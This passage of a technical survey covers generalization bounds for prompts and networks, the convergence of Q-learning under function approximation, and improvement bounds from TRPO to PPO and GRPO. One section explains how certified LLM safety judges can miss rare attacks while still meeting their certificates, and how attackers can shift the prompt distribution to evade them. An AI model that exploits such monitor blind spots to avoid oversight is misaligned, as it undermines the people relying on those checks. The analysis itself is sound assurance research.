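Generalization bounds can also be computed for prompts. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) measured a prompt's length by how improbable its wording was under a language model. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a test error of 11.2% and an upper bound of 46.8%. A longer prompt, optimized only for accuracy, had a slightly higher test error of 14.1%, but its bound was 95.3% for the same number of examples.

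### Did learning theory need rethinking?

Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2016 that nobody had found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple." Wilson replies that description length is such a measure and that the theory behind it is decades old. He also argues that fitting noise is not unique to deep networks. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x, can fit pure noise exactly and still give a sensible curve on structured data. Wilson calls this a soft bias, meaning that the model can represent almost any function, but training tends to select a simple one when it fits the data. Zhang and colleagues had reported a similar case, in which a kernel method without regularization fitted every training label on handwritten digits and had a test error of only 1.2%.

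Wilson is right about the inequality, which needs little more than Hoeffding's 1963 result and a suitable code. But it is useful only after someone has found a short description of the network, and it does not explain why training on photographs or text produces networks that have one. Wilson acknowledges part of this gap, calling it an open question why larger models seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. Nagarajan and Kolter had also found that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in their examples.

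Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that most of these results concern a modified network. The results generally don't limit how far that network differs from the original, so a tight bound for the modified network need not apply to the original. The objection is fair, but their own bound fails the random-label test. In the version they compute, the bound on the generalization gap depends on how the training examples are spread over the data space and not on the trained network, so it could be just as small for a network that had memorized random labels, whose true gap is enormous.

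### What the bounds certify

One answer to Than and Phan's objection is to deploy the stand-in itself. A company could use Lamb and colleagues' compact judge or Zhu and colleagues' student and accept the loss of accuracy. Qiu and colleagues' bound also applies to the student, while a normally trained model of the same size has no such guarantee.

The theorem that Qiu and colleagues use averages over the ways each training text could have continued at each point, given the words before it, so it does not directly cover entirely new documents. For fine-tuned models, the original model must also be independent of the examples used for the certificate. The proof would not apply if the developers had already trained the original model on the same public benchmark, and outsiders often cannot check whether they did.

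All these bounds limit an average, which rare failures barely affect. If a model answers a million requests a day and one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, it gives 100 dangerous answers a day. Those answers add only 0.01 percentage points to its error rate, whereas even the 80-bit judge with 300,567 examples has a margin of 1 point. A judge could even miss every instance of an uncommon attack and still satisfy its certificate. A held-out test could show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in 10,000, but it would need about 30,000 examples without a failure.

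A certificate also no longer applies if conditions change. Lamb and colleagues require the monitored model, its settings, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the distribution of user prompts to stay the same. Attackers who discover what a judge misses will send more of it, which changes the distribution of prompts. Zhu and colleagues give a bound for a new distribution, but it needs labelled examples from that distribution and amounts to a held-out test.

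For a single finished model, a held-out test is usually better evidence, even under unchanged conditions. If Lamb and colleagues had set aside half of their 792 examples, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a margin of about 6 points instead of 19, with no need to compress the judge. However, their method can use all the labelled examples for both training and certification. It also simultaneously covers every adjustment with a short description, so a team can retrain the judge many times and choose the best version on the same data. Choosing that way would make an ordinary held-out test unreliable.

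## Convergence of Q-learning, from tables to neural networks

The bounds on test error all assume that examples come from one fixed distribution. In reinforcement learning, the agent's policy affects which situations it encounters, so the data change as it learns. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, has a convergence theorem that holds despite such changes, but only when the agent keeps its estimates in a table. The applications that made Q-learning famous used a neural network instead.

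### Q-values and the Bellman update

At each step, the agent observes the *state* x of its environment, chooses an *action* a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state y. The probabilities of each reward and each new state depend only on x and a. A reward that arrives k steps later counts γᵏ times as much, where the *discount* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

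The *Q-value* Q*(x, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state x and acts optimally from then on. An agent that knows these values can act optimally by always picking the action with the highest one. They satisfy the *Bellman equation*,

Q*(x, a) = E[r + γ max_b Q*(y, b)],

where E averages over the possible rewards and next states, and b ranges over the actions available in y.

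Suppose we replace every entry in a table of estimates Q with the right-hand side of this equation, calculated from the old table. If no old entry was wrong by more than e, then the maximum over b is wrong by at most e. The discount multiplies that error by γ, and the reward adds none, so every new entry is wrong by at most γe. An update that shrinks distances in this way is a *contraction*. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) surveys the theory that follows from this property, starting with Banach's theorem that repeating a contraction leads to the same solution from any starting point. Cutting the largest error at least 100-fold takes 44 updates of the whole table with γ = 0.9, and 459 with γ = 0.99.

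This calculation requires the probabilities of every reward and every next state, which an agent usually doesn't know. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, uses experience instead. After each step, it changes one entry:

Q(x, a) becomes (1 − α)Q(x, a) + α(r + γ max_b Q(y, b)).

The step size α determines how far the entry moves towards the new target. The target includes the agent's own estimate for the next state, and using one estimate to correct another is called *bootstrapping*.

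### The theorem of 1992

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every entry converges to Q*(x, a) with probability 1 if four conditions hold:

1. There are finitely many states and actions, and the table has a separate entry for each pair.
2. The rewards are bounded.
3. The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
4. For each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum.

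The step sizes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the fourth condition, but a constant α of 0.1, under which random rewards would keep the entries fluctuating for ever, does not.

In their proof, Watkins and Dayan imagine that the agent writes each step of its experience on a card and stacks the cards in order. The stack defines an artificial game. To take action a in state x, the player searches down from the top for a card that records that pair, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α, the step size on that card. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state it records and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching. If no matching card is left, the player receives the initial estimate for that pair. Watkins and Dayan showed that the current Q-learning table contains exactly the optimal values for this game. As the stack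 grows, the game's average rewards and transitions approach those of the real environment, so its optimal values do too.

The theorem holds however the agent chooses its actions, as long as it keeps trying all of them. An agent can explore at random, or learn from records of someone else's behaviour, and still find the values of the optimal policy. Learning about one policy from data produced by another is called *off-policy* learning.

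Requiring infinitely many visits is a strong condition, but Watkins and Dayan pointed out that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in a random environment with fewer. Later work added convergence rates. In Chen and Maguluri's simplest setting, with independent samples, step sizes that shrink as 1/k can make the mean squared error fall roughly as 1/k. A constant step size α gives faster progress at first but leaves an error roughly proportional to α.

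The first condition is the one that fails in large problems. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions. An image of 84 × 84 pixels in 256 shades of grey has more than 10^16,000 possible versions, so an agent that learns from a screen will almost never see the same image twice, and a table has nothing to offer for an image it has not seen. The usual remedy is *function approximation*, which estimates values with a formula that has far fewer parameters than there are states. In the linear case, someone describes each pair by a list of features φ(x, a), and the estimate is Q(x, a) = w·φ(x, a). Q-learning then changes the weights:

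w becomes w + α(r + γ max_b Q(y, b) − Q(x, a))φ(x, a).

With a neural network, the gradient of the output replaces φ. In both cases, correcting one estimate also changes others. Watkins and Dayan had already warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table.

### How one weight can diverge

The simplest failure involves two states and a single weight, w. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published the example in 1997, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses it. The first state has feature 1 and the second has feature 2, so their estimated values are w and 2w. The first state always leads to the second, and there are no choices to make. Every reward is zero, so setting w = 0 gives the correct value for both states.

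Suppose the agent updates only from the first state. Its target is γ·2w and its current estimate is w, so

w becomes w + α(2γw − w) = w(1 + α(2γ − 1)).

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies w by 1.098, and 100 updates multiply it by about 11,500. Each correction raises the first state's value towards the second's, but raises the second's by twice as much. In a table, the second entry would stay fixed, and the first would settle at γ times the second.

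Updating each state as often as the agent visits it would correct this. Suppose that at each step in the second state, the episode ends with probability 0.1 and otherwise the agent stays there. Every episode then consists of one update from the first state, some number of updates for staying, and one for ending. The first update multiplies w by 1.098, each update for staying multiplies it by 1 − 4α(1 − γ) = 0.996, and the update for ending multiplies it by 1 − 4α = 0.6. Since staying never increases the size of w, each episode multiplies w by at most 1.098 × 0.6, or about 0.66, so w goes to zero.

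The weight w still grows if the two states are updated equally often. An update from the second state multiplies w by 0.956 on average, so one update from each state multiplies it by 1.05. To prevent this growth, the data have to include the second state about as often as the agent visits it.

### Baird's example and the deadly triad

One weight cannot give two states independent values, but divergence can also occur when there are enough weights, as a counterexample in *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) shows. Its usual textbook form has seven states and eight weights, which can represent any set of values. Six upper states have the values 2wᵢ + w₀, each with its own wᵢ, and the lower state has the value w₇ + 2w₀. All rewards are zero. The policy being evaluated always moves to the lower state, but the agent updates all seven states equally often.

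If w₇ starts at 10 and every other weight at 1, the upper states have a value of 3 and the lower state has a value of 12. With γ = 0.99, the target for every state is 11.88. The updates for the six upper states each raise the shared weight w₀ by 8.88α, while the update for the lower state reduces it by only 0.24α. The rise in w₀ increases the lower state's value, which raises the target for the next round, and the weights grow without limit.

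Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved that the weights converge with probability 1 if the agent follows a fixed policy, learns from the states that this policy visits, and uses a linear formula with independent features and suitable step sizes. The theorem covers a family of methods called TD(λ), where λ ranges from 0 (bootstrap after one step, as above) to 1 (wait for all the rewards). The error of the estimate they converge to is at most (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times that of the best linear estimate. For γ = 0.99, that factor is 100 at λ = 0 and 1 at λ = 1, so the guarantee at λ = 0 allows a poor estimate.

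The theorem applies only to estimating the value of a given policy, not to finding a better one. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) extends it to environments in which the next state depends on more than the current one, but notes that Q-learning with a linear formula still has no general guarantee of convergence. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also found a one-parameter nonlinear formula that diverges even when trained on the states the policy itself visits, so the theorem does not carry over to neural networks.

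These failures arise from combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, a combination that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook calls the *deadly triad*. Dropping any one removes the standard counterexamples, but each is useful. Function approximation lets the agent handle large problems, bootstrapping lets it learn before an episode ends, and off-policy data let it reuse old experience and learn about the best actions while exploring others.

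### Backgammon and Atari

The first famous success of reinforcement learning with a neural network was TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained in the early 1990s to play backgammon by playing itself. The version with 80 hidden units, trained on 1.5 million games, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. TD-Gammon combined bootstrapping with a nonlinear network, but it didn't use off-policy learning, since it learned from the positions that its own play produced.

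Gordon later explained part of this in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, which proved that the algorithm behind TD-Gammon cannot diverge when it estimates values with a linear formula. At worst, the weights oscillate forever within a bounded region. The proof does not cover TD-Gammon's neural network, which is nonlinear, and the region may include weights that produce bad policies as well as good ones.

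For about two decades, few game programs built on this success. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and too inaccurate for games, and that the failed projects of many master's students seemed to confirm this. In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind presented the *deep Q-network* (DQN), which combined all three parts of the triad. It learned seven Atari games from the screen image, beating earlier learning methods on six and a human expert on three. The 2015 version played 49 games with the same design and settings, and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. It scored 401 in Breakout, compared with the tester's 32, but scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

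The 2015 version relied on two techniques to stabilize learning. *Experience replay* stores up to a million recent steps and trains on small random batches of them. Successive screen images are nearly identical, so random batches give more varied data. Replay allows each step to be used several times. It also makes the data more off-policy, because the store includes steps taken under older policies.

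A *target network* is a copy of the network, used to estimate the value of the next state. Its weights stay frozen for thousands of steps and are then replaced with the current network's weights, so a correction to the current network can't immediately change the target it is trained toward.

In the two-state example, a target network slows the divergence but does not stop it. While the copy is frozen at w′, the target for the first state stays at 1.98w′, and w approaches that value. If the agent refreshes the copy every 100 updates, the weight nearly doubles between refreshes. Growth that took 100 updates without a target network takes about 1,400 with one. Neither technique came with a convergence proof, and *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (2023) still describes DQN as not provably convergent.

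### How often deep Q-learning diverges

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often the triad causes divergence in practice. They trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings, three times on each of 57 Atari games, for a total of more than 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100 in magnitude. They counted a run as *soft-diverging* if any estimate exceeded that limit.

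Not one run produced the invalid numbers that come from unlimited growth. Impossible estimates were common, however. With plain Q-learning, 61% of runs soft-diverged, and the frequency depended on the settings:

| Setting for plain Q-learning | Change | Soft-diverging runs |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of real reward before bootstrapping | 1 to 10 | 94% to 21% |
| Preference for surprising experiences in replay | none to strongest | 52% to 77% |
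| Network size | small to larger | 53% to 67% |

The first two rows fit the theory, since less bootstrapping helped and more off-policy data hurt. The third row does not fit, because van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less.

Part of the problem was the maximum in the target, which tends to select overestimated values. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5. *Double Q-learning* reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and evaluating it with another. Together with a target network, it cut soft divergence to about 10%. With the same correction but no frozen target, the rate was 33%.

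Estimates often climbed above a million and later fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the two-state example by adding a second adjustable parameter, u, which made the values w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). These first grew and then converged to zero. This suggests that extra flexibility can help a network recover, although one small example is not enough to show that it generally does.

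The optimizer may be another reason why no run produced invalid numbers. The experiments used Adam with a step size of 0.0001, so each update moved a weight by roughly that amount, however large the error became. The 20 million frames allowed about 1.2 million updates, which could move a weight by little more than 100 in total. The weights could not grow exponentially, so the absence of invalid numbers is weaker evidence of stability than it appears.

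High estimates usually went with low scores, but in some runs with estimates around 1,000 the agent still played fairly well, because it only needs to rank the actions correctly. Larger networks soft-diverged more often but also achieved the best scores, so a practitioner who cared about scores had reason to accept the instability.

### Attempts to regain convergence

Baird's own remedy, the *residual gradient*, applies ordinary gradient descent to the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Unlike Q-learning, which treats the target as fixed, it accounts for how the target changes with the weights. In the two-state example, the difference is 0.98w, and each update multiplies w by 1 − 0.1 × 0.98², or about 0.90, so w converges to zero.

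Residual gradients can learn the wrong values when outcomes are random. Suppose a state is equally likely to lead to a next state worth 0 or one worth 1, and ignore the discount. The correct estimate for the first state, 0.5, has an average squared error of 0.25 on individual samples, and training can reduce that error by wrongly moving the two next states' values closer together. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) derives this bias in the squared error, which equals the variance of the target. Removing it requires two independent samples of the outcome from the same state and action, which a simulator can supply but ordinary experience rarely does. Residual gradients also tend to learn slowly.

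*Gradient-TD* methods, which Sutton and colleagues developed from 2008, avoid the second sample by training an extra set of weights. They minimize the part of the Bellman error that the features can represent, and they converge with a linear formula even on off-policy data. For control, the variant Greedy-GQ converges to a minimum of its objective, but the resulting policy need not be good. Van Hasselt and colleagues noted in 2018 that practitioners had not widely adopted such methods and that most did not extend to neural networks. DQN already worked, while these methods added weights to train and settings to tune, and their guarantee mostly covered only linear formulas.

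Theorists also tried to justify the target network. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) proves convergence for linear algorithms in which the target moves slowly, its weights stay within a fixed range, and a penalty discourages large weights. In *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022), Chen, Clarke and Maguluri instead cap the estimated values in the target. They give an example in which Q-learning diverges with or without a target network but becomes stable with the cap. Both results concern modified algorithms, and the penalty in the first also changes the solution. Practitioners had adopted the target network years earlier because it improved scores, and the proofs gave them little reason to add the other modifications.

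*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) studied when a network's update is still a contraction. To a first approximation, the neural tangent kernel determines how much correcting one Q-value changes another. If the agent updates all state-action pairs equally often, the update is guaranteed to shrink the largest error only if, for every Q-value, the combined effect of the other corrections is less than (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) times the effect of its own. For γ = 0.99, that is 1/199. In ordinary networks, corrections affect other Q-values far more than this, so the condition mostly explains why the guarantee fails. The paper also introduced an algorithm that cancels these effects within each batch. It matched or came close to the best methods on simulated robots without a target network, but it has to solve a system of equations for every batch.

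Normalization has had more practical influence. *Layer normalization* rescales each layer's outputs to a standard size, which limits how much larger one state's features can be than another's. In 2024 Matteo Gallici, Mattie Fellows and colleagues proved that layer normalization can make bootstrapping converge on off-policy data without replay or a target network, given wide layers and a suitable penalty on the weights. Their algorithm, PQN, was competitive with much more elaborate methods on Atari and ran up to 50 times faster than DQN. CrossQ, also from 2024, used a related kind of normalization to remove target networks in robot control. Researchers had a practical reason to adopt these methods, because they made programs simpler and faster.

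### The linear case in 2026

Even for linear formulas, it is only partly known when plain Q-learning converges. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) gave sufficient conditions for an agent that explores according to a fixed rule. Roughly, the agent's data must resemble what the optimal policy would produce, which is hard to check without knowing that policy.

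Another approach lets exploration depend on the current estimates. In 2024 Sean Meyn proved that the weights stay bounded if the agent mostly chooses actions with high estimated values but keeps a suitable amount of randomness. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) showed how fast the weights approach a bounded set. Neither result requires changing the Q-learning update.

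Bounded weights can still converge to the wrong answer, as Mehta and Meyn (2026) showed in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*. Their example has two states, two actions and two features, and the agent minimizes costs instead of maximizing rewards. The first feature is the true Q-function, so the weights (1, 0) are exactly right. The second is the Q-function for a different set of costs. With little random exploration, Q-learning has a second stable solution close to (0, 1). In 500 runs from a starting point chosen to lie between the two solutions, about half went to each.

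The wrong solution in the example persists because the two sets of costs are identical for the two state-action pairs that the wrong policy uses and differ only for the other two. An agent that follows the wrong policy therefore sees costs that match its false estimates, and it explores too rarely to correct them. From the first state, the wrong policy has a total discounted cost of about 6.56, compared with 2.92 for the optimal policy.

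Choosing actions entirely at random removes the wrong solution here, whereas in the two-state example the fix was to learn from the agent's own visits. Mehta and Meyn also give a one-weight problem in which a fixed random rule leaves no solution. A residual-gradient method also has trouble, since its objective has two minima in the same example.

*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives a convergence test for individual problems. With a fixed data distribution, the average Q-learning update multiplies the error in the weights by a matrix. The matrix depends on which actions currently have the highest estimates, but it is always one of a finite set, with one matrix per policy, or a weighted average of them. The *joint spectral radius* of the set is the largest long-run growth factor per step that any sequence of these matrices can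 produce. If it is below 1, the average update converges exponentially to a unique solution. In one of the paper's examples, with three states and two actions, there are eight matrices and the radius is at most 0.968, so the error eventually halves at least every 22 steps or so.

A problem can fail the test even though Q-learning converges on it. Lee and Lim describe a single state with two actions whose features are 1 and −2. A positive weight is multiplied by 0.397 at each step, so it shrinks. A negative weight is multiplied by −1.304, which makes it positive, after which it shrinks too. The radius is 1.304 because it is calculated as if the weight could be multiplied by −1.304 at every step, although this can happen only once.

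The test is also hard to use at scale. A problem with twenty states and four actions in each has about a trillion policies, and building the matrices requires the transition probabilities, which Q-learning was designed to do without. Counterexamples show that plain linear Q-learning does not always find the right values, so new results can only narrow the conditions or change the algorithm.

### What this means for assurance

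If the four conditions hold, more training brings the values in a table closer to the truth. But neither longer training nor a stable learning curve is evidence that a network's values are getting closer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) warns that these algorithms can settle on a poor policy without any sign that they have done so.

Divergence is easier to catch than convergence to a wrong solution. If rewards never exceed 1 and γ is 0.99, an estimate above 100 must be wrong, and a monitor can flag it with almost no computation. A false but stable solution like Mehta and Meyn's passes that check. They recommend training several times, estimating how well each resulting policy performs, and keeping the best. This is sensible, but as with a held-out test, the evidence covers only the policy tested. Methods that adjust the policy directly, such as policy gradients,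 need the same kind of check.

A convergence proof would also not show whether the reward describes what people want. The Atari experiments clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that one step size would suit all the games. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost can be worth 1,600, but with clipping each counts as 1. An agent with perfectly accurate Q-values would choose two pellets over the ghost if it could reach them equally soon and nothing else differed. All four conditions of the 1992 theorem could hold while the agent learned to maximize the clipped reward instead of the game's score.

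## Guaranteed improvement at each step, from TRPO to PPO and GRPO

Q-learning estimates values and derives a policy from them, whereas *policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. After the agent acts for a while, an update makes the actions that turned out well more probable. A bad update can ruin the policy, and the next update then has to rely on data collected with the ruined policy. A theorem from 2015 describes an update that can never lower the expected reward. The method built on it, *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), only approximates that update, and the successors used to train today's language models approximate it even more loosely.

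### The improvement bound

Here μ is the old policy and π is the new one. The *advantage* A(s, a) is how much more discounted reward the agent can expect from state s if it takes action a and then follows μ than if it follows μ from the start. If the expected discounted reward from a state is 10 under μ, and taking a certain action first would raise it to 12, that action's advantage is 2. In any state, the advantages average to zero when actions are sampled from μ.

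The *total variation distance* between the old and new policies in one state is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, which equals the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. If the old policy goes left 50% of the time and the new one 60%, the distance is 0.1. Let D be the largest such distance in any state.

From the old policy's experience, one can estimate how much the new policy will gain:

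L = average of (π(a|s)/μ(a|s))·A(s, a), divided by 1 − γ.

The ratio corrects for the new policy's action choices, but the estimate still uses the states that the old policy visits. Suppose an agent can stay outside a room, which is worth 0, or enter it. Inside, a safe action earns 1 and a risky one loses 10. The old policy enters 1% of the time and always takes the safe action. Both decisions depend on the same network weights, so one update can change both. Suppose the agent now always enters and takes the risky action half the time. The estimate still gives the room a weight of 1%, so it predicts a gain of 0.935 (ignoring discounting), but the expected return actually falls by 4.51.

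Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, limited this error by extending a 2002 result of Sham Kakade and John Langford to all policies that choose actions at random. In the slightly tighter form that later papers use,

true gain ≥ L − 2ξγD²/(1 − γ)²,

where ξ is the largest absolute advantage. The penalty contains D² because L correctly counts the first time the new policy departs from the old one and goes wrong only over later departures. An error therefore takes at least two departures within the roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps that matter.

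Maximizing the right-hand side cannot make the policy worse. If the new policy equals the old one, L and D are both zero, so the right-hand side is zero. The maximum is therefore at least zero, and the true gain is at least as large as the maximum. Repeating the update gives a sequence of policies whose expected reward never falls. The argument assumes the advantages are known exactly.

### Why nobody runs the provable version

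With γ = 0.99, ξ = 1 and an estimated gain of 1, the right-hand side is positive only if D is below about 0.007. (The original theorem has a 4 in place of the 2, which lowers the limit to 0.005.) An update that is guaranteed to improve the policy can therefore move at most about 0.7% of the action probability in any state. At that rate, a policy that picks the right action half the time would need about 70 updates to pick it 99% of the time.

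A larger estimated gain doesn't help much. Moving an amount D of probability can produce an estimated gain of at most 2ξD/(1 − γ), so the penalty outweighs the gain once D exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, or about 1%. The bound can guarantee a gain of at most about 0.5 per update, although with these numbers two policies can differ by as much as 100. Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small.

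### TRPO replaces the penalty with an average constraint

TRPO maximizes L subject to a limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. It departs from the theorem by using a fixed limit instead of the penalty, averaging the divergence over the states visited instead of taking the maximum, and ignoring errors in the estimated advantages.

The limit in the robot experiments was 0.01, which allows an average total variation distance of up to 0.07. Even if the distance were no more than 0.07 in every state, the theorem's penalty would be about 99 with γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1, whereas the estimated gain could be at most about 14.

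TRPO still worked well. It learned swimming, hopping and walking in simulation, while a similar method with a fixed penalty never learned to hop or walk forward. On a pole-balancing task small enough to test limits on both the average and the maximum divergence, limiting the maximum gave similar results but slightly slower learning. Schulman and colleagues observed in their experiments that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement".

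Later theorems recovered part of the guarantee. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proved an improvement bound that penalizes the average divergence, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) derived a limit on how much worse a TRPO-style step can make the policy. Every update can still make the policy worse, within that limit.

### PPO replaces the constraint with clipping

TRPO needs second-order information about the policy, and it doesn't work with some common network designs, such as those that share weights between the policy and the value estimate. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a simpler method, PPO, that needs only ordinary gradients. Let r be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. For each action in the data, PPO maximizes

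min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it, and ε is typically 0.2. If the advantage is positive, raising the action's probability improves the objective until r reaches 1.2 and has no effect after that. If it is negative, the incentive to lower the probability stops at 0.8.

On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping, 0.74 with the best KL penalty, and −0.39 with neither.

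Clipping removes the incentive to go further but doesn't keep the policy inside the range. At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so the first gradient step is the same as without clipping and can overshoot. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) points out that the objective is flat once a ratio is past the limit, so nothing pulls the ratio back. Gradients from other actions can push it further.

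### GRPO drops the learned value estimate

When PPO trains a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. To estimate advantages, PPO trains a second network, the critic, which predicts the reward. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the language model.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which removes the critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, 64 in that paper. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four responses gets a reward of 1 for being correct and the others get 0, the correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. In the basic version, every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a valid step in a failed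 solution is penalized along with the errors.

Dividing by the standard deviation also means that the objective, unlike L in the theorem, no longer estimates the gain in average reward. The only correct response in a group of 64 has an advantage of 7.9, while each correct response has an advantage of 1 when half the group is correct.

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds a KL penalty, but the penalty measures distance from a fixed reference model, not from the previous policy. In the DeepSeekMath experiments, the model was updated only once per batch of responses, so every ratio was 1 when the gradient was computed and clipping had no effect. The resulting 7-billion-weight model solved 51.7% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, more than any open model of up to 70 billion weights in the paper's comparison. DeepSeek-V3 was also trained with GRPO. The method's appeal was practical, since it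 reduces the number of model copies in memory from three to two, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

### What PPO does in practice

Two studies by a group at MIT and the company Two Sigma tested whether TRPO and PPO work for the reasons their theory gives. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) compared the algorithms' estimates during training with much more accurate measurements of the same quantities.

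- *Gradients:* Implementations usually estimate the gradient from about 2,000 steps of experience. On a simulated humanoid, these estimates correlated poorly with one based on ten million steps, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative.
- *Values:* The critic's predictions were off by about 50%. Even so, agents trained without a critic earned almost ten times less reward.
- *Estimated gain:* Early in training, updates that raised the objective also raised the true reward. Later, PPO's updates often raised the objective and lowered the reward, even with far more data than usual. With that much data, TRPO's objective followed the true reward much more closely.

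The agents kept improving throughout training, but the theorem could not explain this improvement because its conditions did not hold.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined why PPO outperforms TRPO. The standard PPO code contains nine additions that the PPO paper barely mentions or leaves out, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually reducing the step size. The researchers trained at least 80 agents for each combination of algorithm and task, and the table gives average rewards.

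| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with similar additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

Removing the additions from PPO eliminates all of its lead over TRPO on Walker2d, 79% on Hopper and 60% on Humanoid. Adding them to TRPO closes 52% of the gap on Walker2d and 90% on Hopper, and puts TRPO well ahead on Humanoid. The share of the gap that the additions explain depends on whether they are removed from PPO or added to TRPO, but they matter at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

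The evidence on clipping is less clear. PPO without clipping performed indistinguishably from the full algorithm on Humanoid, but on Walker2d it scored 13% lower, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Rawat's summary, that the two perform indistinguishably, fits only the Humanoid result. The unclipped agents also used step sizes five to eight times smaller. The smaller steps may have partly replaced clipping, which could explain why these agents did so much better than the unclipped agents in the 2017 experiment.

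Engstrom and colleagues also found that the largest probability ratios consistently exceeded PPO's limit, although the average KL divergence stayed small in well-tuned runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises monitoring the divergence even when clipping is used, to detect destructive updates.

### Rare and common tokens

Language models make the weakness of clipping worse because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens, most of them very improbable. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two tokens:

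| Change in a token's probability | Ratio | Probability moved | PPO with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | clips |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | allows |

The second change moves 19 times as much probability as the first, but only the first triggers clipping. The theorem limits how much probability moves, and the ratio of one sampled token is a poor measure of that. In practice, the tokens clipped most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which matter for reasoning.

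Qi and colleagues also derived improvement bounds for language models, whose rewards usually come at the end of a response and aren't discounted. If responses have at most T tokens and ξ is now the largest absolute reward,

true gain ≥ L − 2ξT(T − 1)D².

The penalty grows roughly with the square of the response length. If a correct answer earns 1, certifying an update with an estimated gain of 0.1 requires D to be below about 0.0002 for responses of 1,000 tokens and 0.000014 for responses of 16,384 tokens, the maximum length in the paper's largest experiments.

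A second bound replaces the penalty with 4ξ times the expected sum of the distances at each token. Qi and colleagues recommend it for long responses because it avoids the square. But L can't exceed 2ξ times that sum, so the right-hand side is never positive. The bound can therefore limit the harm from an update but not guarantee an improvement.

Their algorithm, DPPO, stops pushing a token's probability away from its old value once the change is too large. One version measures the change as the absolute difference in the sampled token's probability, and another uses a KL divergence calculated from the same two probabilities. Both allow the rare token's increase. The KL version blocks the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, but the absolute-difference version would allow it at the threshold of 0.2 used in most of the large experiments, because the fall is 0.19. That threshold is also more than 14,000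 times the value of D that the bound would require at the maximum length, so DPPO does not restore the guarantee.

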